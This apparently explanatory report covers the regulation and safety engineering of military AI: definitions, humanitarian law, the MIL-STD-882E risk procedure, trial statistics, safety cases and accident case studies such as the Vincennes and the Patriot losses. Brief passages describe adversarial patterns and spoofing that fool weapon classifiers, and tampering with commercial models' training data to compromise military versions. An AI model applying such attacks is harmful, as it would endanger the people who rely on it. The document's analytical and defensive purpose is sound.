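# Military AI safety regulation at national and international level, and the case for sustained safety work

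## What military AI is and who makes rules for it

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for weapons, targeting support, command, intelligence, cyber operations or logistics. To the extent that governments regulate it, they do so through defence ministries' internal rules, legislation, supplier contracts, joint declarations and treaties. The claim examined here is that all of these depend on continuing safety engineering, which is the systematic work of identifying hazards, reducing their risk and showing with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the claim is true, a rule can stay in force after that work stops, but nobody can any longer tell whether the systems it covers comply.

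### Four uses

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts uses ranging from autonomous weapons to logistics as military AI in its *Frequently asked questions*. Four uses matter most for rule-making because the person in charge has a different role in each.

Weapons with autonomous functions carry out part of an attack by themselves. Russia has used its Lancet drone widely in Ukraine. The Lancet is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it among weapons that reportedly use AI to pick targets.

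A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. An American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, meaning an established acquisition programme, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

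Militaries now also use large language models, the general-purpose models behind civilian chatbots, for staff work. Scale AI, an American company, has demonstrated one called Defense Llama. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it under command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. These models can also run as agents, which use software tools to work towards a goal they are given, without a person prompting each step.

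AI in command and control helps coordinate a whole force. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports sent through chatbots. Units use it to keep their drones out of each other's way and to tell friend from foe. CSIS expects command-and-control software to make more and more of the decisions in an attack, from detection to the choice of weapon.

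The four categories overlap. Maven is a targeting aid and, according to the same think tank, also the intended backbone of American command and control. A decision-support system can also change category without new software. If officers approve every target it proposes without checking, the human decision becomes a formality. The ICRC lists this kind of over-reliance among its main concerns about such tools.

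### Autonomy is one property, AI another

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and much the same as the one in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person launches the weapon, which then strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the radar signature or the speed and shape of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon hits, and may not know when or where it will hit.

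The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as a guided missile does. With a human "on the loop", the operator watches and can halt an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon doesn't need an operator to select targets or watch.

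This definition does not require AI. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that has defended American warships since 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without anyone pressing a trigger. It does this without machine learning, the technique by which a system picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software, as the ICRC notes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. Mines also fit the definition, and they are cruder still. A weapon can also use AI without meeting the definition, as when a missile uses it to navigate or a drone uses it to sort video, while a person makes every decision to fire.

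The distinction matters in practice because rules about autonomy and rules about AI cover different systems. A rule about autonomy covers the ship's gun but not Maven. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a rule about AI, applying to systems that need machine learning to function, with the risks this brings, and that contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. Their rule would cover both the Lancet and a targeting aid, but not the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition of the late 1980s whose simple tracking functions behave predictably.

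CSIS keeps the autonomy test but wants to apply it to software as well as munitions, so that a program that picks targets and commands drones to strike them would itself count as a weapon. Such a program may already pass the test if the wording is read literally, but CSIS complains that officials still picture a drone when they read it.

Even definitions that use the same words can cover different things. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 excludes them, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. The *Rolling Text* (2025), from the expert group discussing autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), characterised such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, and specified that it still counts when an operator has set the target's parameters.

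A rule-maker's choice between these definitions depends on which hazard concerns them most. Those who fear that people will stop choosing whom to kill will define military AI by autonomy, while machine learning is the better marker for those concerned about unpredictable software. Autonomous weapons that rely on machine learning raise both concerns, which is why they dominate the debate.

### What the law of armed conflict demands

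International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. Three of its rules matter most for military AI.

Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The status of a target can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. Soldiers who surrender gain protection at once, but sensor data may look much the same whether a soldier is laying down a rifle or about to raise it to fire.

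Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must judge this before the attack, counting foreseeable indirect harm as well as harm from the blast itself. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

Precautions are the practical steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians as far as feasible. These steps include verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

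All three rules bind people, not machines. A commander who fires at a chosen target can apply them to that target. In the ICRC's reading, the user of an autonomous weapon must apply them at the moment of activation to every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. This is feasible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Armies mostly keep to such limits today, using autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

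Not every government agrees with the ICRC that new treaty law must set those limits. The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Whether a given system does so must be settled by measuring its performance, not by legal argument.

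In a legal weapons review, a state checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully before putting it into use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty already bans that type of weapon, as with chemical weapons or blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

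The second question depends on how reliably the sensor detects what it should, how well the target profile fits real military objects, and how accurately the strike lands. The ICRC holds that a weapon fails this test outright if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and it doubts that a weapon that continues learning after launch could pass. Not all states have accepted these positions. States and the ICRC agree that a state reviews its own weapon and need not disclose the result. They also agree that a favourable review establishes only that lawful use is possible, and that the commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

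### Safe, lawful, secure and effective

Officials and companies often use "effective", "safe", "secure" and "lawful" as if one implied the rest. A weapon is effective if it achieves its military purpose. It is safe if, for a stated use, the risk of unintended harm to its handlers, its own side and bystanders is acceptably low. It is secure if an adversary cannot take it over, corrupt it or fool it. Whether it is lawful depends partly on the weapon itself and partly on each use of it.

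The ICRC discusses the case of a munition that seeks out one type of enemy troop carrier. Over empty desert, it may have all four qualities. If the same munition, unchanged, is launched along a road where civilians are fleeing in trucks of similar shape, it is still effective because it still finds troop carriers. But a commander who could reasonably expect the trucks to trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack.

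Suppose next that the commander's own army drives the same model of carrier, and the munition attacks one of them. That is a safety failure, but it breaks none of the three rules above, which exist to protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. Or suppose that the enemy learns which signature the sensor looks for and reproduces it on something harmless, which is known as spoofing. A munition that worked perfectly in peacetime trials would then strike decoys or, worse, whatever else the enemy had chosen to disguise. Evidence for one quality therefore does little to establish the others, and a ministry that has only a legal review knows little about safety or security.

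### Where civilian AI law stops

Many of the procedures that a regulator of military AI would want already exist for civilian products. The European Union's AI Act provides for high-risk systems to be assessed against set requirements before sale, monitored afterwards, and reassessed when a substantial modification affects compliance. It also defines a category of "serious incident", which includes a person's death. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private bodies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the marked-up text, shows that the EU left this exclusion unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

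Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one language model to both banks and armies keeps its duties under the Act for the civilian market, and some of the work it does to comply may also benefit the military customer. On the natural reading, the army's own use of the model stays outside the Act. The boundary is harder to find in security work short of defence, where Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to the difficulty of telling national security from public security.

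The other European instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights obligations. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention entirely, with no similar proviso.

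Both exclusions rest on who has the power to legislate, not on a finding that military AI carries less risk. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its remit, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it proposed that the EU join the convention. The reasoning behind the AI Act's exclusion, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that national security belongs to the member states and that public international law is the "more appropriate" framework for defence. International law governs the use of these weapons, but it has no equivalent of the Act's product regime, with assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards. The closest equivalent is the weapons review, in which each state assesses its own weapons.

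### Five layers of rules

The remaining rules are made specifically for armed forces. They come in five layers, which differ in who writes them and how easy they are to undo.

| Layer | Who makes it | Example | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry directive | A defence ministry, for its own staff | Directive 3000.09 (2012, reissued 2023) | The ministry can rewrite it or waive parts of it |
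| Statute | A legislature | The US defence act for fiscal 2024, under which the ministry must notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days | Only new legislation can repeal it |
| Contract | A ministry and a supplier | Terms of use for a company's AI model | Binds the two parties, for as long as the deal lasts |
| Voluntary declaration | Governments | The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, with 58 endorsing states by November 2024 | A state can ignore it without breaking the law |
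| Treaty | States | Additional Protocol I; the CCW's protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers | Binds the states that join |

The layers interact. The American statute in the table leaves the content of the directive to the Pentagon but requires it to tell legislators when the directive changes. Contracts can set limits that no law imposes, which can lead to disputes. The Congressional Research Service has published a separate paper on one such dispute, between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

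The layers also involve a tradeoff between detail and force. Directive 3000.09 covers details such as tests against adversaries who take countermeasures, but in June 2026 a single presidential memorandum was enough to order an update within 90 days. Additional Protocol I firmly binds its parties but contains nothing about software, let alone a model that behaves differently after an update. A treaty on autonomous weapons could in principle be both detailed and binding, but the states in the CCW, which decide by consensus, have yet to settle whether their talks should produce binding rules at all, as Anews reported after the convention's latest review conference.

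## How weapons are made safe and what machine learning changes

Armed forces had to worry about weapons killing the wrong people long before machine learning, and they have an established procedure for reducing that risk, called system safety. American programmes follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue lists the version amended in September 2023 as the current one (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F would follow if the department approved it. The rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued for one of its test centres in May 2026 still cite edition E.

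### From a list of hazards to a signature

A drone could patrol an assigned area, pick out vehicles with a learned image classifier, and dive at any it classes as an enemy troop carrier. It would be an autonomous weapon system because no person confirms the target. Under MIL-STD-882E, the drone would go through eight steps.

The programme manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They open a tracking log that both the company and the government can read, and they list the requirements the design must meet. Since its 2023 amendment, the standard has named civilian harm mitigation as one of these requirements. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the change to a Pentagon action plan, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or reduce its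 explosive yield.

In the second step, engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the crew's tasks and the intended environment, using accident records from similar systems. For the drone, they might list that the classifier could mistake a farm truck or one of the army's own carriers for an enemy troop carrier, that the drone could lose satellite navigation and drift out of its area, and that the warhead could arm while soldiers are handling it.

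The third step is to rate each hazard by severity and probability. Mistaking the farm truck for a target could kill people, so its severity is Catastrophic. Probability is harder to rate because, under the Air Force test centre's rules, it is "without meaning" unless it refers to a specific period of exposure. Suppose the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, and a flight passes 40 such vehicles. If the errors are independent, this 0.1% error rate per vehicle gives a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.999^40) of at least one wrongful attack per flight.

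The risk matrix then combines the two ratings. The numerical bands below are the standard's examples, and a programme may replace them if it documents its choice.

| Probability | Catastrophic (a death, or a loss of $10 million or more) | Critical (permanent partial disability, or $1 million or more) | Marginal (a lost working day, or $100,000 or more) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
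| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

At 3.9% per flight, the drone's hazard is Probable and its risk High. Lowering the risk to Serious requires showing a rate below one in 1,000 flights, and lowering it to Medium requires showing a rate below one in a million. The matrix does not distinguish between rates in that range, so a weapon that kills a bystander once in 2,000 flights gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000.

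In steps four and five, the programme chooses safeguards and builds them in. The standard ranks safeguards by how well they work. The best is to remove the hazard, for instance by taking off the warhead and using the drone as a scout. Next come design changes, such as a smaller warhead, and then engineered features that interrupt an accident as it unfolds, such as a boundary the drone cannot cross. Warnings to the operator rank fourth, and procedures and training come last. A programme should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where someone could die.

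Another safeguard, and the first many people would suggest, is an operator who confirms each target. The Air Force test centre puts human error in safety-critical work at between one in 1,000 and one in 10, so its rules don't count a human check as lowering a hazard's probability below Occasional. A Catastrophic hazard at that level is still rated High on the matrix. The rules cover the centre's own facilities and not weapons in the field, but the same reasoning applies. If a classifier errs on one truck in 1,000 and the operator misses one error in 100, multiplying the rates puts only one truck in 100,000 at risk, but this is valid only if the two kinds of error are independent. They won't be if the operator is judging the same blurred picture that misled the classifier.

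In step six, engineers verify that the safeguards work, in part by causing failures on purpose. They might jam the drone's navigation signal and see whether it stays inside its boundary.

A named official must then accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the policy in a National Defense Industrial Association briefing (NDIA, 2015), the armed service's acquisition executive accepted High risks, a programme executive officer accepted Serious risks, and the programme manager accepted lesser ones. A representative of the units that will use the weapon must also agree to any Serious or High risk. No rating bars the drone from service. The procedure has force because a senior person must sign for a documented danger, and its value depends on the quality of the evidence behind the rating.

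The eighth step continues for the life of the weapon. The programme office updates the log as software, users and missions change, and an official must accept any new or higher risk. According to earlier NDIA slides, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment.

### Grading the software

Software gets extra treatment because, according to the Department of Defense standard, engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from historical data as they can for a pump or a fuse. Instead, they grade software by how severe an accident it could contribute to and how much control it has.

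There are five grades of software control. Software in the top grade acts on dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention. The second grade leaves time for an operator or an independent mechanism to intervene. In the third, a person or another system must complete the command, and there are redundant safeguards against each hazard. Software in the fourth grade informs decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident. Software in the fifth does not affect safety.

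The drone's targeting software belongs in the top grade if nobody can stop it after release, and in the second if a supervisor has time to abort. At Catastrophic severity, both grades require the most rigorous checking, in which the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, then carries out in-depth safety tests. With a confirming operator and redundant safeguards, the software would drop to the third grade, and the team could leave out the code analysis. A targeting aid that never fires anything can also fall in the third grade, which covers safety-critical information "used to make critical decisions". Having a person fire the weapon therefore does not by itself exempt a decision-support system from the standard.

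A team that skips the required work must record the software's contribution to the risk at a default level, High for the most critical software. The programme manager then chooses between paying for the work and asking a superior to accept the risk. For ordinary software both options are available, because engineers know how to do the work.

### What a learned component breaks

Requirements analysis depends on having written requirements. A tester can check a requirement such as "arm no sooner than three seconds after launch". Nobody can write the equivalent for recognising a troop carrier, covering every combination of angle, light, mud, damage and camouflage, so engineers train a classifier on labelled pictures, which take the place of the specification. Tests can then establish how often the classifier agrees with the labels, but only on the kinds of picture that somebody thought to collect.

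Code analysis has a similar problem, because the code that runs a neural network is short and generic, while the network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that mean little to a reader. This also makes failures hard to explain. When ordinary software fails, engineers can usually find the faulty line, correct it and show that the fault has gone. If a weapon attacks a farm truck, its classifier may have reacted to the truck's outline, its shadow or the churned-up road beneath it. Engineers can add the image to the training data and retrain the classifier, but a correct answer on that image doesn't prove they have removed the cause. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to audit the basis of such decisions with high confidence.

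The classifier may also meet conditions unlike those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Performance can fall sharply even when the change would seem irrelevant to a person. They also describe how testing can make a system worse. In their example, an army trains a system on data from many climates, including the tropics, but field-tests it only in temperate Europe. Engineers adjust it until it does well in the European tests, which makes it perform worse in the tropics without the test results showing the decline.

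Enemies can cause failures on purpose with adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model err. A pattern of paint or tape might make the classifier mislabel a truck that any soldier would still recognize. Spoofing a known signature exploits a rule that the weapon's designers wrote. They may not know about the quirk that an adversarial pattern exploits, in which case they can't list it as a hazard in step two.

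When engineers update ordinary software, they can often work out which functions a change affects and test those again. But retraining the classifier can change its answer to any picture, including those it used to get right. Replaying stored footage through the new version is cheap and will catch some of these regressions, but it can't replace flights in new conditions. Under the rule on acceptances, the official's signature for the old version also doesn't cover the new one.

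### How many trials it takes

If analysis can't show that the classifier is safe, trials have to carry more of the burden. The statistics for this are simple. A system that fails with probability p on each trial will get through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with failure rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

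n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Duration of the clean run at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | Under a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | 82 years |

The third row shows what it would take to move the drone's hazard from High to Serious by trials alone, which is expensive but feasible. The fourth row shows what it would take to move it to Medium, which is not feasible for any programme that flies real aircraft.

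One failure in 2,995 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000, so the drone misses the target of one in 1,000. The testers can't then extend the run to 4,742 trials and claim success if nothing else goes wrong, because a plan that allows this second chance passes a drone with a true rate of one in 1,000 about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. They would have to choose a longer run in advance. Repairing the fault or updating the software creates a different system, so strictly the count starts again from zero. A team that flies 100 trials a day and retrains the classifier every month would spend practically the whole month re-establishing the previous claim.

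Simulation can avoid the cost, and the standard allows models and simulations where safety tests aren't feasible. A computer can run three million simulated flights, but these establish the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulator's designers never thought of refugees towing trailers, the simulation won't include them. Showing that the simulator resembles the battlefield is a separate task that also requires real flights.

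All these figures assume that trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose the testers make 30 passes at each of 100 sites. The passes at one site share the same trucks, light and road, so their results tend to agree. With even a mild correlation of 0.1 between them, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the 3,000 passes by 3.9, leaving the equivalent of about 770 independent passes. A clean record then supports a rate below about four in 1,000 instead of one in 1,000.

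War breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because the enemy helps to choose the cases. If the classifier always mistakes a civilian truck with a certain roof frame for a troop carrier, and such frames appear in one trial scene in 2,000, the drone has a 22% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure. An enemy who notices the weakness can fit the frames to hundreds of trucks to draw drones away from its real carriers. The failure rate then depends on how many frames the enemy fits, and can rise far above one in 2,000. Every drone with the same software shares the weakness, so a bigger fleet doesn't average it out. More trials of the same kind can't show how the drone will perform against an enemy who is looking for exceptions, because they only test it under trial conditions.

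### Safety cases and limits on use

No single test settles whether a weapon is safe, so engineers need a way to combine different kinds of evidence and expose the gaps. The traditional tool is the safety case, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. It divides one main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The people who write it should also look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim fail, to avoid collecting only favourable evidence.

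For the drone, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe when used against troop carriers, in one named area, on flights of up to 20 minutes. Part of the argument could look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | 2,995 failure-free encounters, sampled from terrain and traffic like the area's | New vehicle types, a change of season, enemy patterns |
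| Few civilian vehicles enter the area | Recent surveillance | A new evacuation route |
| The drone cannot leave the area | Flights with the navigation signal jammed | A false signal that the drone accepts as genuine |
| The fielded software is the version that passed the trials | Records of every version and installation | An update without new trials |

The second and third rows depend on runtime limits, which are restrictions that apply while the weapon is operating. They are powerful because they reduce exposure even if the classifier doesn't change. On a flight past 40 civilian vehicles, the chance of a wrongful attack was 3.9%. If commanders confine the drone to a stretch of front where it meets a civilian vehicle on only one flight in ten, the chance per flight falls to about one in 10,000, and the risk on the matrix falls from High to Serious. Showing a rate that low directly would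 take nearly 30,000 flights without a wrongful attack. With the limit in place, 2,995 vehicle encounters without one, combined with good evidence about traffic, could be enough. But if a column of refugees arrives, the chance immediately returns to the old figure.

Time limits work similarly. They also reduce the risk of acting on old surveillance, because a drone that must land after 20 minutes can't keep flying for long after its commander's information goes out of date. A few lines of conventional software can enforce a boundary or a timer, and engineers can check that code with ordinary methods. A limit on target type is weaker, because if the classifier decides what counts as a troop carrier, the limit fails whenever the classifier does. A second sensor that detects something different, such as heat or radar reflection, would strengthen the limit.

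After the drone is fielded, engineers need to monitor it to keep its safety case valid. They can compare the pictures it collects with the training data, have people label a sample of those pictures, and investigate near misses. American policy now requires something similar. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that under an instruction in force since 8 September, parts of the department must set risk requirements for each use of an AI-enabled capability, check its performance benchmarks before deployment, and monitor them continuously in operation.

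Monitoring is difficult in combat. Often nobody can visit the wreck to learn what the drone hit, and a one-way drone destroys its own recorder. Even if observers would have noticed every error, a hundred flights without a known one support only a failure rate below about 3%. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways their operators can't detect. Monitoring works best when it is used to suspend a system once conditions leave the range covered by the safety case, and that requires someone to have written the range down.

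### Commercial models in military use

The drone's makers at least chose its training data and know what it will be used for. Armed forces that adopt commercial foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, often have neither advantage. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, reports that companies are increasingly secretive about how they develop these models and what data they use. A tester who doesn't know the training data can't tell whether a test resembles it, which makes distribution shift hard even to define. The tester also can't rule out that the training data included the test questions.

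Khlaaf and West, who work at the institute, also point out a security problem. Because the commercial and military models are not clearly separated, someone who tampers with the commercial model's training data or parameters can compromise the military version before a defence ministry receives it. Company secrecy and military classification keep outsiders from checking.

Khlaaf and West object mainly to the kind of evidence that AI developers offer. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, whereas AI companies tend to report general benchmarks, such as sets of puzzles, which are weak evidence of how a system would perform at target acquisition. The companies also report red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, but Khlaaf and West argue that this cannot replace military test and evaluation unless someone first defines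 the military use and the harms that matter there. They consider the companies' safety cases similarly imprecise. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets an existing target, but on their reading, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to set the target.

They would like those targets to be numerical, like the safety integrity levels used in civilian engineering. The lowest level tolerates a failure on up to one demand in 10, and the highest on fewer than one in 10,000. By the formula above, establishing the lowest level through trials alone would take 29 runs without a failure, and the highest about 30,000. Their argument needs an amendment, because the Pentagon's own standard doesn't rely on failure probabilities for software and prescribes rigorous analysis instead. Foundation models differ from other military software because this analysis doesn't work on them, not because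 other software has generally met a numerical target through trials.

Language models solve some problems that their training data did not contain, so another of their claims, that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", is too strong. The case against using these models for targeting still holds, because nobody can predict how well a model will do on an unfamiliar task, and errors build up when one model feeds another. If transcription, translation and target matching are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

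Khlaaf and West, who are critics of the developers, report that companies call advance evaluation overly burdensome and that enthusiasts expect future models to overcome present faults. Others propose judging a model against average human performance. Khlaaf and West reject this because AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human error. The comparison still matters to a commander who has to choose between the machine and a tired analyst, but an average doesn't show that a thousand copies of one model will make the same mistake together, whereas tired analysts' mistakes vary.

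Opinion within the Pentagon has varied. Task Force Lima, which the department set up to work out how to evaluate these models, looked mainly at what they could do. It ended with the creation of a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". According to Khlaaf and West, the department has said little about how the cell tests models. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, was more cautious and advised against commercial models for operational use. The September 2026 instruction addresses part of the criticism by tying risk requirements to particular uses. It also treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Suppliers must keep records of the models used in software work and the significant datasets used to generate or test the software, but as Harper describes these records, they would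 not oblige a supplier to reveal what data its base model was trained on.

The AI Now Institute concludes that there is a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence can provide sufficient assurance. For software that picks targets, that conclusion follows from the standard, since the hazard is Catastrophic and the required analysis is missing. The case is weaker for a model that drafts supply reports, which the standard would grade near the bottom. But the grade depends on how the output is used, so the same model would belong in a higher grade if an intelligence cell started pasting its summaries into a target list.

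## What accidents, wartime use and experiments show

Trials can't fully establish how a weapon will behave in war, so regulators also have to learn from accidents, reports of current fighting and experiments. The best-documented accidents involve air-defence systems that ran on conventional software. They still matter for military AI because the crews, like anyone who supervises a fast machine, had minutes at most to decide which information to believe.

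### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

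The Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. An operator on the ship queried the aircraft's transponder, which replies with an identifying code, and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because his device picked up replies from a set distance. He had first set it to the Bandar Abbas area and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. The ship's Aegis system recorded only the airliner's civilian code, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen that the senior officers used.

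One officer saw the aircraft climbing and said that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Around two minutes later, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was losing height as it approached. The tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The crew member's own console would have shown the climb, as would that of the captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed the report on without looking. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit what they already believe.

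The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. About 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, he decided to fire. The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, and he normally left the smaller readouts to operators who were better trained to use them. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because an aircraft at the true height could still have attacked. But he also wanted the large screens to show whether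 an aircraft was climbing or descending. That recommendation is in tension with the finding on Aegis, because system safety treats a display that leaves out what the person firing needs to know as a fault in the weapon system, even if every sensor works.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

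The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The Patriot's computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, and it identified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. Its criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

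An encrypted reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the mistake. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They received no reply and fired, which their rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

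| Cause | Vincennes | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tracked the airliner correctly, but changed its track number during the flight, after which the old number referred to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away | Used missile criteria broad enough to include a descending jet |
| Interface | Left altitude off the large screens and required manual adjustment of the transponder query | Gave the Tornado's crew no warning that their transponder had failed |
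| Training | The ship missed two regional exercises because it deployed early, and the officer coordinating air defence hadn't completed his qualification | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |
| Command | The captain moved his best air-defence officer to his side, which left a less experienced one to check incoming reports | The battery operated before its communications equipment arrived, and planners ignored Patriot positions when they set the return route |

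The crews made opposite mistakes. On the Vincennes, people believed spoken reports that contradicted accurate data on their own consoles, while the Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented either accident, because a person approved both launches. Neither accident supports a general instruction to trust the machine more or less. The useful remedies were more specific, such as a better display, narrower criteria, and transponder checks both before and after take-off.

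In April 2003 Patriots also shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a military investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among three sites provides little more assurance than one site's judgement if all three rely on the same data or assumptions.

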